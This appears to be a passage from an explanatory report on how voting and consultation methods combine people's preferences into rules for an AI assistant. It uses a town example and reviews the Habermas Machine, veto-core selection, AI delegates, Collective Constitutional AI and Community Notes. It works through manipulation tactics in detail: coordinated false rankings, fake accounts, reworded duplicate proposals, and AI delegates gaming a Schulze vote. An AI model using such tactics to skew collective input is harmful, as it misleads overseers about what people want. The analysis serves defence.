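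They also describe a test that applies to any strategyproof rule. For each person, the other people's reports must determine a menu of possible outcomes, and the rule must give that person their favourite from the menu. In the vote on local firms' prices, the other four votes let the resident who wants 40% produce any median between 5% and 10%, and an honest vote gets him 10%, his favourite in that range.

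Lotteries have no welfare guarantee either. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare. The worst case is when a small group very strongly prefers one outcome and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, much as in the dispute over emergency repairs.

To see how much this matters in practice, they estimated people's preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. Across the four datasets, the random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare, and it lost less where majorities were larger. But in the language model data, which covered 2,387 people, the random dictatorship, ordinary RLHF and the policy that maximised total welfare each left some people worse off than if the AI had chosen at random.

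These comparisons measure how much welfare a strategyproof rule loses when people are honest. They don't show how much it would save when people lie, because Wojtowicz and colleagues treated the recorded choices as people's true preferences. The calculations also depend on whether the chosen features capture what people care about.

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose another remedy for the people who lose out, maximising total welfare while keeping everyone above a minimum. This guarantees the minimum only according to the preferences people report, so a resident might misreport theirs to get more protection.

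Designers of a random dictatorship also have to decide how likely the AI is to follow each person. They must fix these probabilities before anyone reports, or people could lie to increase their own. In ordinary RLHF, developers make the same decision less visibly when they choose who does the labelling.

### Charging for influence

VCG payments give the best result in the table. Suppose the five residents' weights are in pounds. The scheme adds up the honest reports and puts emergency repairs at the top. Nobody pays, because no single report changes the outcome. Even if the scheme accepted any number, one of the first three residents would have to claim a weight below −1.80 to change the setting on her own. She would gain 20p from the change but owe £3.60 for the loss to the others.

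The scheme is vulnerable to groups that coordinate their reports. If the first three residents all report −1, the setting changes and none of them pays anything. For each of them, the other four reports add up to zero, so her calculated effect on the others is no loss. The scheme also measures preferences in money, so a wealthy resident's mild annoyance can outweigh a poorer resident's medical need even when both report honestly.

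Kleine Buening and colleagues cite several proposals for payments in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a language model to people's preferences. Many of these extend VCG. The researchers think payments are often impractical, so they designed their own method to work without money. They also discuss a scheme by Hao and Duan that gives more weight to labelers who prove accurate over time. That could work for factual questions, but a preference for local plumbers can't be checked against a correct answer.

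Payments suit commercial uses better. An and Du describe an auction in which advertisers' language models jointly write an advertisement, such as one that mentions both an airline and a hotel. Each advertiser bids, and a higher bid gives its model more influence over the next word. If the method for combining the models meets a monotonicity condition, the auction can charge something like a second price, which is set by the next-highest bid. A town would find it harder to justify such an auction for its assistant's values, because it would be selling influence over them.

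Engineers can also train a neural network to set the payments. They usually penalise the network for its regret, the most that any participant could gain by lying. A second program estimates regret by searching for profitable lies. This estimate is another proxy subject to Goodhart's law. An and Du warn that a weak search underestimates regret, so a mechanism can look nearly strategyproof in training and then fail against people who search harder.

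### Evidence that labelers lie

The case for these defences rests mostly on theory. Kleine Buening and colleagues raise the possibility that labelers might misreport to promote views they favour. An and Du reason from the Borda result that labelers have an incentive to lie once they understand the rule, and they list resistance to strategic feedback as an open problem. Their review cites no observed case of labelers misreporting to promote views they favour. The other recent survey, by Halpern and colleagues, focuses on how training combines sincere disagreements.

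Strategic lies would also be hard to detect. In comparison data, a shopkeeper who pretends to prefer the labelled list looks the same as one who really does, and someone who exaggerates looks like someone with firm opinions. A labeler who earns a fixed fee and never uses the finished model has little reason to lie strategically, and is probably more likely to be careless than dishonest. The town's residents have a much stronger motive, because they will live with the assistant and some will gain or lose orders through it. Evidence about paid labelers would therefore be a poor guide to how residents would behave.

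## Writing and selecting a statement that a group will endorse

Every voting rule needs a list of options, which somebody has to write. The plumber question had only three options, but a language model can write hundreds of drafts in minutes and predict how residents would rank them. The council could use a model to search for wording that every group endorses. The search works only if the predictions are accurate and people who endorse a text agree on what it commits the assistant to do.

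### The Habermas Machine

The best-known system for this kind of search is the Habermas Machine. Google DeepMind researchers built it and named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of the system with 5,734 adults in the UK. Small groups, usually of five, discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, spending about 15 minutes on each.

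1. Each member privately writes an opinion, about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model trained for the task drafts 16 candidate group statements from these opinions.
3. Another model, the personalised reward model, predicts how each member would rank the candidates.
4. The Schulze voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the winner becomes a finalist. The machine repeats the drafting and the simulated vote until it has four finalists.
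5. Members rank the finalists themselves, and the Schulze rule picks a winner.
6. Each member privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine drafts revised statements, and members rank those too.
7. Members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as taking each finalist from a separate batch of 16 drafts, so members see only four of the 64.

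The Schulze rule compares options two at a time. If one option beats each of the others by a majority, it wins. Sometimes the majorities run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. With three options, the rule then ignores the narrowest majority. The rule also stops identical drafts from splitting the vote.

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators received training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but members endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found them clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's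 view. The mediators were ordinary participants, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional.

The critiques also helped. In three further samples, members preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put effort into the revision, so the researchers had 245 new participants write critiques and then rank revisions from two versions of the machine, only one of which received their critiques. Participants ranked that version's revisions higher. Groups were also less divided after using the machine, but not after people simply read one another's opinions.

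The winning statement had no consequences for the participants in these experiments. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the machine relies on people stating their opinions sincerely, and that repeated use might teach some of them to manipulate it. They call for red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to break a system. The machine uses rankings partly because ratings would reward people for overstating how much they like or dislike an option. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to rankings, so some false rankings will still benefit the people who submit them.

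Group members may also be able to game the critique stage. The machine weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers in the first round, but gave minorities more than their share after the critiques. A member of the majority who wants different wording could therefore gain by writing as a dissenter. This is only a conjecture, and members who never see each other's opinions would find it hard to judge which lie would help them.

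### Predicted endorsement and vague wording

The machine discards 60 of 64 drafts based on the reward model's predictions of members' preferences. Members' vote on the four finalists can correct random errors in those predictions, but it is much less effective against systematic ones. Suppose one draft in ten contains a phrase whose appeal the model overestimates so badly that a draft with the phrase wins every batch that includes one. Each finalist then has an 81% chance of containing the phrase, and there is a 44% chance that all four contain it, which leaves members no way to vote it out.

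Systematic errors in the model's predictions are plausible. In 2026 Tessler and colleagues warned that language models may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English. They suggested showing members the predictions so that members can correct any errors. The council could also put one randomly chosen draft on each ballot and check whether members rank it as low as the model predicted.

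Even accurate predictions can favour an empty statement. Suppose ten residents consider the three plumber rules and a fourth draft, the earlier promise to treat everyone "fairly".

| Residents | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four shopkeepers | Local firms first | "Fairly" | Compromise | Price order only |
| Three householders | Price order only | "Fairly" | Compromise | Local firms first |
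| Three others | Compromise | "Fairly" | Local firms first | Price order only |

Without the vague fourth draft, the compromise wins, beating "local firms first" by 6 to 4 and "price order only" by 7 to 3. With it, the Schulze rule selects the vague draft, which beats "local firms first" by 6 to 4 and each of the other two by 7 to 3. All ten residents have answered honestly, but they understand "fairly" differently, and they will discover this when somebody asks for a plumber.

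In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues warn that a machine that maximises endorsement among many people might produce short, bland statements. The experiments with small groups show no sign of this problem, since raters found the machine's statements more informative than the human mediators'. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for the concern, from an experiment that mixed people with AI agents. Groups with a high proportion of agents converged strongly, but on more abstract and less informative wording. People's resistance to AI-generated expressions was also weakest in these groups. The agents were participants, not mediators, so the finding may not apply to a machine that drafts statements.

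A council could check for hidden disagreement by asking each resident, before the vote, what the assistant should do under each draft when someone wants a plumber. All ten should give the same answer for the compromise, while their answers for the vague sentence would split 4, 3 and 3. Endorsement ratings and shifts in people's stated positions don't reveal this disagreement.

### Is consensus the right target?

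Some critics object to seeking endorsement at all, however accurately it can be predicted. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reviews several critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not as the goal of deliberation, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to speak for themselves. Palomo Hernández argues that the choices of target, training data and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also argue that technological fixes of this kind depoliticise public decisions.

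Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, are more concerned with how the result is used. They argue that a population has no single will independent of the procedure used to find it, so a poll, a vote and an AI summary can each give a reasonable picture of what people want, but none is the correct one. Revel and Pénigaud therefore want AI summaries to inform public discussion and consider it dangerous to use them for binding decisions.

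Even a high endorsement rate can't answer these arguments, because the critics deny that endorsement is enough. Still, a town that wants an assistant needs a text to train it on, and a map of residents' disagreements won't determine which plumber the assistant should list first. The critiques are more useful as reasons to treat the winning statement as a proposal that residents must ratify. Tessler and colleagues accept this in their 2026 assessment and also suggest that a statement could record both what the group agrees on and what it doesn't.

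Zaghouani proposes a design in which each draft would include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and each clause would link to the contributions behind it. The system would check a link by removing the contribution and generating the text again. In the town, the "fairly" draft would have to include a line saying that residents disagree about whether local firms come first. The removal check would also show how much one resident's opinion, honest or not, had changed the text. The design has no test results yet.

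### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues accept the search for common ground but object to the Schulze rule because it lets a slight majority override everyone else. Tessler and colleagues found in 2024 that minority opinions influenced the winning statements, but this result is an average across their experiments and doesn't guarantee that any particular group will have influence.

Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing from the proportional veto core instead, an idea that Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. The core consists of the options that no coalition can block, where a coalition's blocking power grows with its share of the voters. Let $\mu(S)$ be the probability that the drafting model writes a statement from the set $S$. A coalition $T$, out of $n$ voters, can block a statement $c$ if all its members prefer every statement in some set $S$ to $c$, and

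$$\mu(S) > 1-\frac{|T|}{n}+\varepsilon.$$

The slack $\varepsilon$ makes blocking harder. A statement's critical $\varepsilon$ is the smallest $\varepsilon$ at which nobody can block it, and statements with a lower critical $\varepsilon$ are better common ground.

Suppose there are ten voters and ten equally likely statements, with no slack. Three voters who prefer the same eight statements to $c$ can block it, because the share of statements they prefer (0.8) exceeds the share of voters outside their group (0.7). If they agree on only five such statements, they can't block it on their own.

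If the three sincerely rank $c$ sixth, they can still block it by jointly reporting it ninth, with the same eight statements above it. They gain if the rule would have chosen $c$ and now chooses something they prefer. They could also lose, because they like at least three of those eight statements less than $c$.

A rule that always chooses from the core can also reward a single liar. In Moulin's vote by veto, people take turns striking out the option they like least. Suppose a shopkeeper and a householder are choosing between "local firms first", the compromise and an alphabetical list. Both like the alphabetical list least, since firms would rename themselves to reach the top. The shopkeeper likes "local firms first" best, while the householder prefers the compromise. If the shopkeeper goes first and honestly strikes the alphabetical list, the householder strikes "local firms first" and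 the compromise wins. But if the shopkeeper strikes the compromise, the householder has to use her turn to strike the alphabetical list, and "local firms first" wins.

Under the core, outsiders cannot remove an honest coalition's veto by misreporting their rankings, because whether a coalition can block a statement depends only on the distribution of drafts and its own members' rankings. But the core does not penalize coalitions that use false rankings to block more than they should.

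### Finding a statement in the core

Residents can't rank every statement that a language model might write, so Chooi and colleagues designed an algorithm that works with samples. It draws a batch of statements from the model, then repeatedly picks a resident at random and removes that resident's least favourite of the remaining statements until one is left. With high probability, that statement is in the core with slack $\varepsilon$.

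The batch size doesn't depend on the number of voters, but it grows roughly with $1/\varepsilon^2$, and the researchers prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With a slack of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 10,800 statements. A batch of 30 would contain a suitable statement 95% of the time, but identifying it takes far more statements. If voters compared statements two at a time, the whole process would take about 58 million comparisons. A council that wanted the full guarantee would have to let a model predict most of the answers, so it would again depend on predicted endorsement.

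Much smaller samples worked well in simulations. Chooi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini play 100 voters with different personal profiles, write 100 statements on each of six topics and rank them. They gave each voting rule only 20 voters and 20 statements, then calculated the winning statement's critical $\varepsilon$ using all 100 voters and all 100 statements. On abortion, a veto rule averaged 0.0008, the Borda count 0.0075 and Schulze 0.0108. Plurality voting, which counts only first choices, averaged 0.0865, worse than picking a statement at random.

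Schulze's average critical $\varepsilon$ is more than ten times that of the veto rule, but both are small. A critical $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 means that one percentage point of slack is enough to stop every coalition from blocking the statement. The veto core's guarantee in unusual cases is therefore a stronger reason to use it than its typical results.

The researchers also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement itself. These are the average critical values for abortion.

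| Method | Mixed voters | Conservative voters |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0013 |
| Model knows only the topic | 0.0103 | 0.2775 |
| Model sees 20 statements | 0.0055 | 0.2313 |
| Model sees 20 statements and rankings | 0.0030 | 0.1980 |
| Model sees 20 voters' profiles | 0.0030 | 0.1065 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.1751 |

For mixed voters, the model found good common ground even with no information about them. For conservatives, it usually did worse than chance, even when given 20 of their statements and their rankings of those statements. Chooi and colleagues had expected this, because developers train models to suit the general population. Abortion was an extreme case, and on healthcare the model beat chance for conservatives too. A language model also played all the voters, so nobody knows how large the effect would be with real people. Still, a compromise chosen by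 a model may not suit a town whose residents differ from the general population.

### Who supplies the candidates

Chooi and colleagues compare the two voting rules using a model that writes 99 interchangeable neutral summaries and one statement that insults a minority. Because the Schulze rule stops copies from splitting the vote, the 99 summaries count as one option. If 51% of voters slightly prefer the insult to a neutral summary, the insult wins. Under the veto core, any coalition with more than 1% of the voters can block the insult, because 99% of the model's statements are neutral.

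This protection depends on what the model tends to write. Suppose it writes 99 insults and one neutral summary instead. To block an insult, the 49% who object would all have to prefer more than 51% of the statements to it, but the only one they all prefer is the neutral summary, which is 1%. The majority can also block the neutral summary. The minority therefore loses its veto even though nobody's preferences have changed and everyone reports them honestly.

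Whoever sets the distribution of drafts therefore controls what each group can block, and a small change in that distribution can remove a group's veto. If householders are 40% of the voters, they can block "local firms first" as long as they all prefer more than 60% of the drafts to it. An organiser who prompts the model for "rules that support our high street" might lower the share they prefer from 65% to 55%, and the householders would lose their veto.

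Vague drafts can have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Seven of the ten residents in the earlier example prefer the "fairly" sentence to the compromise. If sentences like it make up more than 30% of the drafts, those seven can block the compromise. Nobody can block the vague sentence unless one group's favourite rule makes up most of the drafts, because the veto core excludes statements that a sizeable group strongly dislikes, and few people strongly dislike a vague statement.

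Giving every possible statement the same weight does not solve the problem, because most possible statements are ones nobody wants. Chooi and colleagues suggest several alternatives. One is to use a base model, which has not been further trained as an assistant and seems to be more politically moderate. Another is to draw a random voter's characteristics and have a model write from that person's point of view. This ties the distribution of statements to the population, but the organiser still decides who counts as a voter, and residents who write their own descriptions can shape the drafts through them.

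A distribution could also give more weight to statements that voters value highly, so that blocking those statements would take a larger coalition. The council would then have to ask voters how strongly they feel, and voters would have a reason to exaggerate.

According to the 2026 assessment by Tessler and colleagues, the Habermas Machine has no special mechanism for producing a varied list beyond avoiding exact duplicates. The council could improve on this by publishing the prompt and a large sample of drafts before anyone votes. It could also let each group supply drafts in proportion to its share of the voters. That would limit the organiser's control, though groups might then choose drafts for their effect on the blocking thresholds.

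Generative social choice, which Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, avoids some of these problems by returning several statements instead of one. Chooi and colleagues explain that this can guarantee representation to minorities without requiring any single statement to be common ground. Vagueness helps less, because a statement can be specific and still represent its group. With three statements, the ten residents could have their three favourite plumber rules.

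But somebody still has to choose between those rules for an assistant that serves the whole town, or give different residents different assistants. The framework also needs a model that can find the statement that scores highest on some function of voters' preferences, which is harder than sampling a statement. If a model predicts those preferences, the search will tend to favour statements whose scores the model overestimates.

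### Delegates that deliberate for their users

Residents may not have time to write opinions and rank drafts for every rule an assistant needs. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a public website where AI agents do this for their users. Each agent interviews its user and saves a profile. It can then join deliberations without the user, and in each one it writes an opinion, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The site applies the Schulze rule to the agents' rankings to pick a winner, and recalculates the result whenever something changes. At the time of the report, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents.

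They first examined whether agents represent their users. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were more alike (average similarity 0.75) than those that followed an interview on the topic (0.65). In the most extreme deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Agents with longer profiles did not write more distinctive opinions. These results suggest that the language models' own views sometimes replaced the users', although only 33 opinions in the comparison came from interviews. Users could correct their agents, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion.

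Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using data from ten deliberations. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the agents' users and how easily a policymaker could act on it. The site's method was the most representative, beating a simple AI summary in 62% of comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other. But its statements scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. When the researchers told a model to be specific, the scores rose to 3.9 and 2.9.

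This is the most direct evidence that broad endorsement favours general wording, but it relies on the two AI judges, which disagreed sharply about how representative the specific statements were. One preferred them to the summary 26% of the time and the other 87%. Low and colleagues suggest having a model rewrite the winning statement to be more specific. People would then need to vote again, because they had endorsed only the earlier text.

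None of these experiments covers users who tell their delegates to exaggerate. Strong language in an opinion adds nothing to its author's vote, because the Schulze rule counts only rankings, though it might influence other agents that read the opinion before drafting statements. False rankings are more promising. Take the ten residents again, without the vague sentence. If all four shopkeepers tell their delegates to rank the compromise last, the majorities form a circle:

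- Local firms first beats price order only by 7 to 3.
- Price order only beats the compromise by 7 to 3.
- The compromise beats local firms first by 6 to 4.

The rule discards the narrowest majority, so the shopkeepers' favourite, "local firms first", wins. One or two shopkeepers couldn't have achieved this alone. The householders can restore the compromise by having their own delegates lie too and rank it first.

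Most people wouldn't work this out, but a capable delegate could. It would also have better information than a member of a Habermas Machine group, because agents on the site can read everyone's opinions. Users can change their rankings until the deliberation's creator closes it, so whoever changes last has an advantage.

Another weakness is that the site places a new statement in the middle of each earlier agent's ranking until that agent reconsiders. If a new statement enters second in each of the ten residents' rankings of the plumber rules, it takes the position the vague sentence had and wins regardless of its content. Someone could add a statement that most users would rank last and hope that the deliberation closes before their agents return. The site could prevent this by requiring most agents to rank a statement themselves before it can win.

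## Protecting public consultations from organised participants

Four shopkeepers could change the result of a Schulze vote by telling their delegates to lie together, when one or two of them could not. A public consultation gives many more people the chance to cooperate. A trade association can tell its members how to vote, one person can register twenty accounts, and a campaign can submit the same proposal in fifty wordings. A rule under which no single resident gains by lying may still be vulnerable to these tactics.

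### Coalitions and duplicate accounts

Suppose a shopkeeper, a taxi driver and a letting agent sit on a committee, and each proposes that the assistant recommend their own trade first. Each proposal gives the person who made it 3 points and takes 2 points from each of the others. The committee decides each proposal by majority vote. If everyone votes honestly, every proposal fails by two to one. Nobody gains by lying alone, because voting for someone else's proposal would pass it and lose the voter 2 points. But if the shopkeeper and the taxi driver vote for each other's proposals as well as their own, both pass. Each of them gains 1 point, and the letting agent loses 4.

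A secret ballot makes this deal fragile, because the shopkeeper would gain 3 instead of 1 by breaking her promise, and the taxi driver couldn't check how she voted. It doesn't stop someone who controls several accounts, because that person doesn't need to trust anybody.

Duplicate accounts can also defeat a rule that coalitions can't. When five residents wanted local firms to be allowed to charge 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% more, the median was 10%. The two residents who want more can't raise it by cooperating, because both already vote above the median. But if the resident who wants 40% registers two extra accounts, the median rises to 20%, and with four it rises to 40%. A random dictatorship has the same weakness. In a town with 1,000 voters, 111 extra accounts raise one person's chance of deciding the outcome from 0.1% to about 10%. Both rules remove the reason to lie on a ballot, but they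 depend on an accurate list of voters.

Extra proposals can also distort a vote. Chooi and colleagues point out that the Schulze rule's protection against copies only works if every voter treats the copies alike. They cite an example by Pierczynski and Szufa in which the protection fails for near-copies, which a campaign can easily produce by rewording its proposal.

### Collective Constitutional AI

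*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used public input to write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a language model. A survey firm recruited 1,002 US adults to represent the population by age, gender, income and geography. The organisers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

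Participants used a version of pol.is to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave. They could add their own statements after voting on 30. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed another 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.

The organisers removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275 statements. They rejected "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because training a model on a principle isn't enough to let it do this. They reworded some statements instead of deleting them.

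Software sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. The organisers scored each statement $s$ by its group-aware consensus,

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s),$$

which multiplies the estimated share of each group $g$ that agrees. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other scores 0.72, while one with 100% and 50% scores only 0.50. The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. They then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that".

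About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did equally well on language and mathematics. People who compared the two models found them about equally helpful and harmless. The researchers had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

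The survey firm selected the participants, so an outside campaign couldn't simply sign up its members. If a campaign did get members in, it could easily block a statement. Suppose the opinion groups have 700 and 300 members, everyone votes, and a statement has 90% support in the larger group and 85% in the smaller, for a score of 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. If 18 recruits join who vote like the smaller group on everything else but reject this statement, support in the smaller group falls to 80.2% and the score falls to 0.722, below the cut-off. Under simple majority voting, the campaign would need 770 recruits to force a tie.

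Getting a statement accepted is harder, because at a threshold of about 80% it takes four extra "agree" votes to offset one "disagree". A campaign could improve its chances by submitting several versions of the same statement. The 275 statements averaged about 139 votes each, few enough for luck to affect which ones passed. Suppose a statement has 82.5% support in both groups, for a true score of 0.68, and 70 people from each group vote on it. It has about a 21% chance of passing. If a campaign submits ten rewordings and different people rate each one, there is a 91% chance that at least one passes. Removing duplicates before the vote would stop the crudest attempts, but some similar statements stayed in, and the organisers merged them only after scoring.

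The organisers had more influence than any such campaign would have had. They discarded about three quarters of the submissions and decided how to merge and reword the rest. Fewer than half of the remaining statements reached their cut-off, which they based on the length of a document Anthropic had written. Huang and colleagues call these decisions subjective. They published the anonymised data and their code, so anyone can check how a different cut-off would have changed the constitution.

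### OpenAI's comparison with the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. According to the news site OODA Loop, OpenAI's team for public input grew out of a grant programme for experiments. OpenAI also ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a later exercise that compared the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English.

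Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had selected, rather than the Model Spec itself. They ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. When the model was GPT-5 Thinking, participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

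OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A researcher read the responses and suggested updates, and a reasoning model suggested changes and kept those that brought the ranking model into closer agreement with the participants. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others, and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Model Spec's hierarchy of instructions.

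A campaign that got into the sample could have shifted the rankings, but it would still have had to convince OpenAI's reviewers. OpenAI had much more control, since it chose the prompts, generated the answers and built the ranking model. It acknowledges that the ranking model had already learned from human preference data, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. The model's rankings may have matched participants' rankings partly because of this training, so the 80% could overstate how much participants agreed with the Model Spec. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

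OpenAI later released a dataset that makes such interpretations easier to check. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) pairs contested prompts with explicit criteria drawn from participants, so that others can see why a crowd preferred an answer. Scores based on these criteria predicted how people outside the original sample ranked answers. Neither the criteria nor the scores can show that participants were sincere.

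Neither Huang and colleagues nor OpenAI lists organised manipulation among the limitations of their exercises. Even if nobody tried to manipulate them, that would be weak evidence that the methods are secure, because participants had little to gain. Huang and colleagues trained a model for a research comparison, and OpenAI could reject any proposal. Fact-checking on social media is a closer test of a consultation with real stakes, because people there have reasons to organise.

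### Bridging-based ranking

Group-aware consensus is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours proposals that win support from people who usually disagree. According to Revel and Pénigaud, pollsters assume that a representative sample reflects the whole population, whereas bridging relies on the assumption that a statement represents the population if otherwise dissimilar people endorse it. A campaign can exploit this second assumption by making its members look dissimilar.

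The best-known bridging system is Community Notes on the social network X. Users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate them "helpful" (1), "somewhat helpful" (0.5) or "not helpful" (0). The core algorithm, called matrix factorisation, predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general level of ratings and $i_u$ is how lenient the rater is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to political orientation. The note's helpfulness score, $i_n$, is the support that remains after accounting for these. The algorithm chooses all these numbers to fit the recorded ratings, with a penalty for large values. X normally displays a note as helpful only if $i_n$ exceeds 0.40.

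Suppose $\mu$ is 0.2 and all raters are of average leniency, with $i_u = 0$. Two raters with a viewpoint of 0.5 find a note helpful, and two with a viewpoint of −0.5 don't. If we ignore the penalty and hold the viewpoints fixed, we can find the score by fitting a straight line to the ratings. At a viewpoint of 0, the line's value is 0.5, so the note scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and stays hidden. Six more supporters with a viewpoint of 0.5 leave the score at 0.3, even though 80% of raters now approve. One more supporter at −0.5 would raise it to 0.47.

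One apparent opponent therefore helps a campaign more than any number of open supporters. The algorithm estimates people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so a campaign can create apparent opponents by having some accounts rate other notes as the opposing side would.

### How many raters an attack needs

Selvam, Baxter and colleagues tested this attack in simulation in *Gaming Consensus* (2026). The seven researchers, four of whom work on Community Notes at xAI, trained a small model to predict a note's position from its text. They then used the predictions to decide how each of 100 simulated accounts should rate 100 existing notes. The accounts' viewpoints ended up spread from −0.4 to 0.4.

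The researchers then calculated how many extra ratings would push a note's score above the 0.40 threshold. They used real ratings that X published up to January 2025 and looked only at notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. The table shows the share of notes that fewer than ten extra ratings could push over the threshold.

| Starting score | Viewpoints from −0.4 to 0.4 | Viewpoints from −1 to 1 |
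|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 | 27.2% | 31.6% |

Selvam and colleagues estimate that ten accounts would cost about \$30.50, nearly all of it for phone plans, because X requires a verified phone number. Their results apply only to the core algorithm. X also looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar, and genuine users may vote a bad note down once it becomes visible. But the search for the best ratings was approximate, so an attacker might need fewer accounts.

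The study also found that a "not helpful" rating can occasionally raise a note's score. Suppose raters at −0.6, −0.5 and −0.4 call a note somewhat helpful, which gives it a score of 0.3 in the simplified calculation. If a rater at −1 then calls it not helpful, the fitted line tilts and is higher at the middle of the scale, so the score rises to 0.74. The real algorithm's penalty would reduce this effect. A consultation that used the same method could count some objections as support.

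A different kind of attack suppresses good notes. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran X's published code on simulated ratings, with 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes. Even when all raters were honest and unpolarised, the algorithm failed to publish 30% to 40% of the helpful notes. When about 12% of raters marked down every helpful note, it published none of them.

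Coordinated raters could suppress notes more selectively. When about 20% of raters marked down helpful notes from one side, the algorithm suppressed all of that side's helpful notes and left the other side's almost untouched. The share of raters needed to suppress 90% of them ranged from 5% to 19%. It was lower when raters were polarised, or when they rated mostly their own side's notes or mostly the other side's. X's algorithm has a filter that removes people whose ratings often conflict with the final results, but it stopped working once there were enough bad raters to change those results.

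The studies measure different things, so their figures don't conflict. A few well-placed ratings can promote one note that is already close to the threshold, but suppressing a whole category takes a sizeable minority of raters. Neither study measures how often people try this on the live system, though Truong and colleagues cite reports of politically motivated down-rating. If their percentages applied to a consultation of 1,000 people, a campaign would need 50 to 190 participants to suppress one side's proposals. They might not apply, because a consultation may use a different formula and has far fewer proposals.

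### Random selection

Selvam and colleagues developed a defence that X has since adopted. X asks some contributors to rate a note and calculates a second score from their ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, X doesn't display the note as helpful. Anyone can still rate any note, but an attacker can't choose whom X asks. If X asked 1% of users about each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the estimated cost of promoting one note to about \$3,000.

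A council can choose everyone in a consultation at random. Suppose a town has 20,000 adults, and 400 of them belong to a campaign. If all 400 join an open consultation along with 600 other people, the campaign has 40% of the votes. A randomly drawn panel of 200 would contain about four campaigners, or 2%.

This calculation assumes that everyone accepts the invitation. If all the campaigners accept but only one in ten other residents does, the campaign gets about 34 of the 200 seats. Paying participants and following up with people who don't reply would reduce the imbalance, but both cost money.

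A panel also includes fewer people. If one resident in a hundred needs a heated room for medical reasons, there is a 13% chance that nobody on a panel of 200 does. The council could reserve seats for such groups, but it would then have to decide which groups deserve them. It could instead let everyone submit proposals and comments and have only the panel vote. The council should draw the panel in public, because an organiser who can quietly redraw it can keep doing so until the panel favours their side.

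### Identity checks and limits on proposals

Checking participants against a register of residents would stop most duplicate accounts, but not the 400 campaigners, who are all real residents. Stricter checks also exclude some legitimate participants, such as people who have just moved to the town. Residents who depend on council contracts may be reluctant to vote honestly if the council can link their names to their votes, so someone outside the council should hold the list.

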